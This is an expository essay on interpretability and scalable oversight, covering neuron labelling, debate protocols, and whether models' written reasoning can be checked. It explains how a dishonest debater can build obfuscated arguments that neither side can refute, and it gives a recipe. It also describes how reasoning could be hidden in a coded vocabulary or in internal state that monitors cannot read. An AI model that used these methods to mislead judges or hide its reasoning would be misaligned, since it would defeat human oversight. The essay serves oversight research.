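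In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

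Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as growth from a single starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the end result would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or several is subjective. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the number as precise. Counting jobs after looking at what a neuron does also gives the interpreter a lot of freedom, so a stronger test is to write the description first and then check its predictions.

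Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. AI agents wrote a short description of a neuron, and a second model had to use it.

| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% correct |
| Stand in for the neuron, when it fires strongly, by guessing its values | recovers 73% of the damage that could be repaired after switching the neuron off |
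| Write new text to make the neuron fire | stronger than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Writing new text is the most convincing of these tests, because it goes beyond the cases that suggested the description. Telling passages from random text is an easier test. A description like "Colorado" will separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, but only a harder comparison, say with passages about Utah, can show that it is precise. Even where descriptions work best, they leave about a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired.

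Tigges and colleagues also found that most of the model's neurons contribute little at any one moment. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the values in the chosen groups, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how this changes with size. The study fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron per second, a person would need more than three days to go through the neurons behind a single token. If 2% to 4% of them were not understood, as in Cammarata's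 estimate for Qwen3-32B, that would be between 5,700 and 11,400 blank lines for every token. The study hasn't tested the 90% figure itself.

So the share of readable judgments could be much lower than the share of readable neurons. If a conclusion depended on a chain of twenty neurons, and each independently had a 90% chance of being readable, the whole chain would be readable only about 12% of the time. A small rise in average loss could also hide a large error on the few tokens that decide a verdict.

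In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model pushes the output towards "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

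The words "at once" make this a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes at different times. The John neuron has a clear effect, but "this neuron adds John" is not a reason to believe that John wrote the fourth Gospel. Facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before the model gave a wrong answer, and most of those neurons stood for something connected with the fact. So each neuron may be readable while the reason lies in how they combine.

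Neurons pass information to later layers through the residual stream, a shared running state to which each layer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that the neurons probably don't combine unrelated concepts, but thinks something similar happens in the residual stream, because compression is much more necessary there. If so, people might be able to label most of the neurons and still struggle to follow the information passed between them.

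It is still unclear how much the labels help in practice. In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours trained into a model. Neurons picked by their descriptions also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asked whether Goodfire's descriptions would stay accurate on unusual material, such as gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The essay proposed as a standard that you should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

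### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

The methods so far look for concepts people already have, but a network may also use concepts that nobody has a word for. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published an attempt to find some of these concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and to teach them to people.

Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal values that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then chose positions that showed each pattern clearly. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

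This study comes closer than most neuron studies to testing whether people can use a machine's concept on new cases, and the grandmasters did so without a definition of the concept. But four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual positions. The selection also favoured concepts that are easy to teach, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn. And a grandmaster who finds the right move may still be unable to explain why it is right, in which case the grandmaster has acquired a learned judgment without the reasons for it.

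The study also counted a player's move as right if AlphaZero would have made it. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games. If people learned an essay grader's concepts in the same way, a rising score would show only that they agreed with the grader more, including where it is wrong.

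## How long an argument grows when people must judge each step

A network whose internal steps nobody can read might still be able to give reasons for its conclusion by writing a separate argument that uses only steps people can judge. A trace is about as long as the computation it records, but this argument has no such limit, so size could become an obstacle again.

Most of the theory comes from research on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The judge looks at only a few steps, so even a very long argument can take little of the judge's time. But someone still has to write the argument and find the steps worth looking at.

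### A million steps and a handful of judgments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start with the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only people can judge whether it is. Paying experts to read a whole contract each time the model needs feedback would be far too expensive.

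Their protocol treats the task as a program with T steps. Some steps are ordinary computation, and others are questions to a person, such as "does this clause contradict clause 12?"

1. The first model writes out all T steps, predicting what a person would answer to each question.
2. The second model points to a step that it thinks is wrong, or accepts the whole transcript.
3. The judge checks only that step.

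An honest second model can find any mistake in the transcript by going through the steps, and if there is none, any step that a dishonest second model picks will pass. The number of human judgments therefore stays the same however large T is. The protocol is called doubly efficient because the verifier does very little work and the honest model does only slightly more than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. People answer the disputed questions during training. Afterwards the models debate without human judges, and users trust the first model's answer unless the second objects.

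The referee in the bisection game had to do one multiplication or addition, and here the judge has to answer one question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits a judge must read when every step is a gate in a circuit. For a circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate the second model disputes, one bit for the gate's claimed output and two for its inputs. This is eight bits for the 29 XOR gates that compute the parity of thirty bits, and 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates.

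People often disagree, so the 2023 protocol also has a version for judgments that vary. Suppose the task is to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. The first model might predict that three quarters of raters would call a study flawed. If the second model objects, actual raters judge the study, and the first model wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

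The number of raters needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the chance that the final answer is "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The number of judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. If a conclusion needs a thousand nearly certain steps all to be right, K is about 1,000 and the saving disappears. The constants are also large, so even with K = 1 the protocol as written takes about 20 million samples of human judgment, though a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

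The main condition for doubly-efficient debate is that the full argument exists and the models can write it. The argument may be very long, but careful people must be able to check it from beginning to end, given enough time. People read less of it in a debate, but the models still have to write all of it. The method also assumes that both models can predict people's answers to any question, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate the models.

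### Why a proof system can't replace the opponent

The proof systems that check a network's arithmetic need no second model, but they don't work when people must judge each step. In the sum-check example, x and y stood for bits, yet the verifier could ask for the value of f at x = 10 and y = 7 because f was a formula, and anyone can put 10 into a formula. Suppose f is instead a lawyer's opinion of a contract, and x is 1 if the contract contains a penalty clause and 0 if it doesn't. The lawyer can judge both versions, but no contract corresponds to x = 10, so the lawyer can't give the value of f there.

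In complexity theory, a black box, or oracle, is something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can use. One central theorem says that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Another makes it possible to write proofs that a verifier can check by reading three bits chosen at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false if the computation can consult a black box.

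Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that if the black box gives random answers, there are computations of t steps that no verifier can check with substantially fewer than t questions to the box. This remains true if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if a cheating prover can consult the box only a limited number of times.

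*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains the idea behind this result. Some computations give the wrong output if a single answer from the black box is wrong. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if people would approve all 100,000 of its passages, and they would reject exactly one. A prover can lie about that passage and tell the truth about the other 99,999, and those true answers don't reveal the lie. Without an opponent to point to the bad passage, the verifier has to ask about nearly all the passages.

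One could replace the person with a network trained to imitate them. Every step would then be arithmetic again, and a system like Sable could prove the result. But the proof would establish only the network's output, which is another learned judgment.

According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), researchers have avoided the limit by assuming either an honest opponent, as in debate, or a robust computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers change. If a computation can tolerate 1% wrong answers, a prover can defend a false output only by giving more than 1% wrong answers. Checking 299 answers at random then has at least a 95% chance of catching a wrong one, however many answers there are in total.

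They think robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. They also suggest creating robustness by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. This helps against scattered mistakes but not against a mistake that most people share.

### A flaw that neither side can find

An honest opponent helps only if it can find the mistake, which could be one wrong step in an argument with a million steps, all of them necessary.

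| How the judge chooses steps | Steps checked | Chance of finding the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At random | 500,000 | 1 in 2 |
| An opponent knows where the mistake is | 1 | certain |
| An opponent knows only that there is a mistake | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often deliberately make arguments whose flaw neither side can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

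They gave a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each in the same way, using new statements B and C, which gives four claims, exactly one of which is false.

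| What is true | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A and C | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A but not C | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |
| B but not A | If B, then A |
| Neither A nor B | If (if B, then A), then A |

Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. Twenty rounds produce 1,048,576 claims, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A, B, C and the rest are true can only guess which one is false.

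A simpler example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. To deny that it has factors, a dishonest debater can pick a suitable number X and claim that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is wrong, but would have to learn something about the secret factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes.

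Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the debates on physics questions. Their judges had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but not settle the question themselves. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and the judge couldn't distinguish it from an honest one. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

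The honest arguments had also become unwieldy. Two examples already contained about thirty claims each, with less than half of the argument worked out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is a lot to ask of a person. For a conclusion that rests on a thousand independent steps to be 90% certain, each step can have at most about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being wrong.

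A debater can't hide a mistake in this way in a gate-level trace, because an opponent can run the same circuit and look for the first line that differs, which takes no more insight than running the circuit did. But an argument can include claims that neither debater knows how to settle. Those claims make the million-step argument hard to judge, and a trace a million times longer would not have them.

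Doubly-efficient debate rules out the RSA trick by requiring the full argument. To show, in steps that people can judge, that there is no factor below X, the dishonest debater would have to check an astronomical number of possible factors. But this requirement also excludes any true conclusion whose full argument is too long to write.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) tries to drop that requirement while still preventing obfuscated arguments. It compares the two approaches using the example of a large software change. In doubly-efficient debate, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. In prover-estimator debate, it has to provide tests that together make it likely that the code is correct, and its opponent only has to say where bugs might be.

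The opponent is called the estimator, and the model that makes the argument is the prover. Each round goes as follows.

1. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims and says what follows from them.
2. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The next round is about that subclaim.

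In the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to judge directly. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the direction of an error, in proportion to its size, and the estimator loses the same number. The prover can also earn these points in earlier rounds if the estimator's probabilities don't fit those from the round before. The stakes rise each round, so a late success outweighs earlier losses.

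An obfuscated argument with ten subclaims per claim and six rounds has a million final claims. If just one of them is false, the opponent in an ordinary debate has to find it. The estimator can instead give each of the first ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false. If the prover doesn't know which one is false either, it will probably choose a true one, and the estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. After six rounds, the error is about one in a million, so the prover gains almost nothing.

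However, an estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover by casting a little doubt on everything. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this. To remove that majority, someone has to overturn 100 of the 400. If they pick the 100 at random, each of the 400 has a one in four chance of being overturned, but the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, and exactly one is wrong, equally likely to be any of them. Each subclaim has a one in ten chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10, the highest value possible with ten subclaims.

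The protocol guarantees an honest prover a positive expected score against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average score low using computation comparable to the prover's own. This holds whether or not the false argument is stable. Both guarantees concern the scores used in training, and neither ensures the right verdict in every debate.

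The guarantee against dishonest provers has practical limits. The estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find one.

Correct arguments lose if they are too delicate, as mathematical proofs are, because one wrong step can ruin them. Even if the prover and the estimator have both judged correctly that every step is right, the protocol can't distinguish such a proof from an obfuscated argument, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a formal proof checker could handle mathematical subclaims, leaving debate for evidence that people weigh up. This might work well for the drug studies. It is less clear what to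 do with a safety argument that isn't mathematical but still depends on every one of its assumptions.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. The July 2026 version defines stability using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

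These results depend on similar conditions. Chen, Kalai and Xi require robustness, prover-estimator debate requires stability, and the version of doubly-efficient debate for varying judgments saves little unless K is small. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that people can trust a large argument only if a search could find even a single flaw in it, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

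### Judges who see only a fragment

Experiments have tested easier versions of this problem. The 2025 commenter says Ought's early attempt to split work among people failed. The system that solved the million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle followed a procedure that people had supplied. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debates between language models, judged by another model, have shown some promise on standard sets of questions. That doesn't establish how well the judge would assess a tiny piece of a very long argument.

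Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, tested a judge that is a small network predicting a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels, as in the first AI debate experiment in 2018. They built circuits that call this judge between 256 and about 67 million times, and had a single prover claim what the output was. Across this range, the verifier queried the judge a median of about 76 times and had at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false output.

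In place of an opponent, the verifier saved the prover's state and restored it before each question about a message, so that no answer could depend on the other questions. Developers can do this to an AI model but not to a person, and it stops working if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

The circuits in this test were designed to be robust, and were probably very robust. For 76 random checks to miss a lie only once in a trillion attempts, about three in ten of the answers behind a false output must be wrong. Few real arguments would still reach the right conclusion with that many errors. The verifier was also faster than running the circuit directly only on large circuits, starting at about seven million consultations. At 67 million, it took an eighth of the time.

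In both this experiment and the Towers of Hanoi experiment, someone specified in advance how the fragments fit together. It is harder to find fragments that support a judgment a network reached in its own way, and neither experiment measures how long the resulting argument would be.

### From the size of a computation to the length of an argument

The ratio between the two lengths depends heavily on the claim.

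| Claim | Work that went into it | Length of a human-judgeable argument |
|---|---|---|
| This 617-digit number is the product of these two primes | possibly an enormous search | one long multiplication, and a primality proof for each factor |
| The XOR circuit computes parity correctly for every thirty-bit input | about 31 billion lines, if someone traces every input | 29 steps |
| A network with a trillion weights gives this score to this token | about 2 × 10^12 operations | about 2 × 10^12 lines of arithmetic, unless someone finds a shortcut |
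| This plan is wise | about 2 × 10^12 operations per token | unknown |

So an argument can be far shorter than the computation that found the conclusion, but it is harder to say how much longer it can be.

Human thinking is presumably a kind of computation, and ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. This suggests that if people could in principle reach the network's conclusion by their own methods, their argument might be only polynomially longer than the network's computation. But the simulation only guarantees that people can reproduce the network's arithmetic and establish what it outputs. They may still be unable to argue from things they accept to the conclusion that the output is right.

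An argument whose length is polynomial in the length of the computation can also be far too long. If its length were the square of the computation's, the argument for a token that took 2 × 10^12 operations would have 4 × 10^24 steps, and a machine writing 10^18 steps per second would take about 46 days to write it. If its length were the cube, the machine would take about 250 billion years.

Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in any reasonable time. The experts' own reasoning is short because it uses sophisticated concepts, but the argument grows when each concept has to be explained to the judge. If every step expands into ten simpler ones, one step becomes a million after six levels. Reusing lemmas can limit this growth, since a concept needs explaining only once, however often the argument relies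 on it.

Lemmas help less with concepts that an expert trusts from experience. After working through many problems, a physicist may feel that one approach to a new problem will turn out messy and another won't. The full justification for that feeling would have to include the earlier problems. The same applies to what a network learns from its training data. Applying a learned rule of thumb may take a few billion operations, but the evidence for it could be spread over trillions of words, and an argument from that evidence might have to go through much of it.

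Nobody has proved a general upper limit on how much longer the argument can be, and there may not be one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote in 2023 that very capable AI systems might carry out computations of manageable length that have no human-verifiable transcript of even polynomial length. Proving this for a particular judgment would be very difficult, because it would require a formal definition of what people can judge. Lower bounds are hard to prove even when each step is a single gate. According to the 2026 analysis of judges' reading, proving that a judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits for some explicit problem with n input bits would show that the problem needs at least 8n AND and OR gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n such gates.

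## Whether the reasoning that models write down is a checkable trace

Before answering, many language models write pages of ordinary language in which they try out cases, correct themselves and draw conclusions. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an argument that a person could judge. If readers could take it at face value, nobody would have to search for an interpretation map, because the words would have their usual meanings.

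The tokens in a model's written reasoning are real values in its computation, since the network reads them before it writes the next one. For example, a model asked for the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1 might write "odd after two bits, even after three, odd after four, so the answer is odd". But the text isn't a trace of the network's operations, because it leaves out the billions of operations behind each token.

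The reasoning a model writes down is a checkable trace only if it meets three conditions. Each step has to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. The answer has to depend on the steps, which rules out a model that would have said the number of ones was odd whatever it had written first. And no step can leave out a large computation. For example, "I counted the ones and got an odd number" leaves out the counting that a reader would want to check, even when the statement is true.

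A gate-by-gate trace meets all three conditions automatically. For written reasoning, a reader who knows the problem can check the first condition. Researchers can test the second by deleting steps and seeing whether the answer changes, which is how *Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) measures whether steps are necessary. The third is the hardest to test because it concerns work that the text leaves out.

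All this concerns the raw text, which *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from explanations composed afterwards, such as the cleaned-up summaries that OpenAI's o1 sometimes showed its users. The paper asks whether the raw text leads to the answer "in any logically interpretable sense", and argues that people too readily assume it does.

### Mazes with the wrong search record

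A program can check a model's steps only if the task defines exactly what counts as a correct step. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and a standard search method called A*. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest score. A cell's score is the number of steps taken to reach it plus the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

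The search record has one line for each cell that A* adds to its list of cells to explore and one for each cell it explores. The researchers' checking program replays a record and rejects it if, for example, a step goes through a wall, A* explores a cell that isn't on the list, or the search leads to a different path from the one given as the answer.

The researchers trained networks with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One network was trained on mazes with their own search records and correct paths. For another, they swapped the search records between unrelated mazes but kept each maze's correct path after the record. A third was trained on only the mazes and correct paths.

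| Training text | Correct paths, familiar kind of maze | Valid records among those | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | none written | 0.1% |
| Own record, then path | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Another maze's record, then path | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The network trained on swapped records writes out an irrelevant search and then usually solves the maze. The record must help somehow, because the network trained without records solves only a tenth of the familiar mazes. But the record doesn't describe a search of the maze being solved, so checking it would teach a person nothing about why the path is right. When networks were trained on a different kind of maze, the swapped version did much better, solving 89.1% of mazes of that kind against 56.2%.

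When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell, then recovered as they swapped more. They concluded that consistent text matters more than correct text. They also speculated that the extra tokens work like a well-chosen addition to the prompt, which needn't mean anything to a person.

They also tried reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and ignores the text before them, which is how developers train many reasoning models. The network with correct records that had started at 56.2% accuracy rose to 89.1%, but the share of valid records among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the network from the table, that share stayed at about 98%. So rewarding only the answers can make the steps worse even while the answers improve, though it doesn't always.

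### The same swap in grade-school mathematics

A maze of fixed size may not need many steps that depend on one another. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swap on word problems that can be made longer. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of a certain organ, the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and the question is how many organs of all kinds a salt marsh has. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 is 16. The program that generates the problems records which quantities each result depends on, so a checker can test whether every step uses the right inputs and gets the arithmetic right.

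The researchers trained networks with 124 million weights on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. Besides swapping solutions, they trained networks on solutions in which the words and numbers of the first few sentences appeared in random order.

| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
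| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Another problem's steps | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The network with swapped steps averages 81.7%, mainly because of short problems. It solves nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. On long problems it does hardly better than always answering 0, which would score about 15% because zeros spread through multiplication. It also does worse than the network that writes no steps, which is the reverse of the maze result. Here the network seems to have solved problems without any help from the irrelevant text.

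The scrambled solutions are harder to interpret. None of them passes the checker. Yet with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the network solves three quarters of the 15-operation problems, compared with a quarter with no steps. Puduppully and colleagues take this as evidence that text can be useful without being a valid derivation. But the answer-only network solves 98% of five-operation problems, so a network may be able to do the first few steps without writing them down and then rely on the readable steps that follow. In that case, the scrambled part needn't contain hidden reasoning.

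Even the network trained only on correct steps sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23 operations. About half of the 750 had no error in form or arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare the steps with the problem to find the fault.

That figure overstates how bad the steps are. In 234 of the 750 cases, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Such accidents are much more common with only 23 possible values than in ordinary arithmetic. Even on the hardest problems, the answer was right 94% of the time when the checker found the steps valid, and 32% of the time when it found them invalid. Valid steps therefore give someone who can't check the answer good evidence that it is correct, even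 though a correct answer is poor evidence of valid steps on these problems.

Earlier researchers had taken solutions that include only the steps the question needs as a sign of planning, and a further test examined such solutions. In the training problems, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers kept the text and asked about a different quantity, the network sometimes continued calculating towards the old one. Among correct answers to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant information. So a solution that looks well planned may be neat partly because of how the training questions were set.

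### From small networks to frontier models

These experiments show that a network can benefit from written steps that mean nothing for the problem, but not that frontier models write such steps. The swapped networks wrote irrelevant text because the researchers had trained them to, and their training data contained no ordinary language. A frontier model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which "therefore" usually introduces a consequence.

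Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained language model, and got largely consistent results. This makes the finding less dependent on training from scratch, though the model was still trained on swapped records. Puduppully and colleagues call direct extrapolation from their networks to frontier systems "unwarranted". The decline on unfamiliar problems is most likely to carry over, because it appeared in a network trained only on correct steps. Confirming this would require testing frontier models, but no program can check each step of free-form English reasoning against the problem.

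### Work that has to appear in the text

The best argument that written reasoning contributes to a model's answer comes from circuit depth. While a transformer processes a token, information moves only upwards through the layers. The last layer's results can reach the first layer only through the token that the network writes. A single pass can do a great deal in parallel, but its depth limits how many steps it can do in sequence.

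In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) recount an earlier result about transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with gates that count. Written steps add the serial computation that such a transformer otherwise lacks.

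Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this for real models. They mark certain points in the computation as interpretable, normally the tokens. For each such point, they consider the circuits that compute it from earlier interpretable points and take the depth of the shallowest. The largest of these depths is the model's opaque serial depth:

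opaque serial depth = max over interpretable points u of ( min over circuits C computing u of the longest path in C )

The circuits' size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, a giant lookup table would make everything shallow.

Each gate takes at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, as in a knockout tournament. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each and one output has a the total depth of 9 when computed this way. The first layer multiplies and applies the ReLU, which adds 2 to the depth. The second multiplies, needs two rounds to add four numbers, and applies the ReLU, which adds 4. The output layer multiplies and needs two rounds of addition, which adds 3. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that works is an upper limit on the minimum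 depth.

For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion weights, the limit on the depth of one pass is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. If a problem needs a million operations one after another, the model has to make at least 86 passes, because 85 would give a depth of only 991,270. So at least 85 tokens have to come before the answer, and part of the work has to go through them.

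This bound is a real constraint, but 85 tokens is only about a paragraph. The bound also applies only to problems with no parallel shortcut. Parity has such a shortcut, the XOR tournament, so the bound doesn't require the model to write down any steps, even for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on widely believed conjectures to claim that some useful problems, including a form of planning, are inherently serial.

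In practice, models need to write things down much earlier than the bound requires. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for a similar measure, which puts a network like the one in the arithmetic experiment at a depth of about 800 for a text of a thousand tokens. Yet without any written steps, the network in the experiment failed on three quarters of the problems with 15 operations. The collapse of the network with swapped steps on long problems is consistent with this. The bound therefore only sets a ceiling, and experiments are needed to find out how much a particular model can do without writing anything down.

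### Why the steps may still be unreadable

The bound would still hold if the text were in a secret code. Someone could replace every word in any transformer's vocabulary with another according to a fixed list, then change the tables that turn words into numbers and back so that the network treats each new word exactly as it treated the old one. The depth and every calculation would stay the same, and the necessary work would still pass through the text, but a reader without the list would see nonsense.

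Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of an interpretable point, so whoever uses their method has to choose the points. They suggest two grounds for the choice. One is that readers may be able to answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and the other is that training may have pushed the model to use words as people do. The second ground is good for a model trained to imitate human writing, but it gets weaker as developers train the model more heavily for correct answers.

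Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave readability out of how they measure the depth of opaque computation. They count a token as a break in that computation if the model first learned it by imitating material people can understand, and if developers haven't since added new kinds of output or made the model treat tokens as a different kind of data. The token still counts even if later training turns the reasoning into gibberish. They chose this rule so that a developer could work out the depth from the design before training starts.

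The measure also doesn't count width, the number of operations that run in parallel. Most of the operations behind a token run this way, so a model with low opaque depth could still do a huge computation between one word and the next without writing it down, and fail the third condition for a checkable trace.

The bound on serial depth also depends on the network's design. Some experimental models pass their internal values back to the first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps in a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 would raise the bound to more than eleven million. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a design in which the model still writes tokens but can carry its reasoning forward in stored internal values. The serial depth then grows with the length of the text, and the words could be arbitrary filler.

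No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by Sheffield and colleagues' measure. Companies don't publish this figure for closed models. In OpenAI's tests, people and programs were much less able to monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than that of the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to this decline, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

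### Whether a weaker reader can follow

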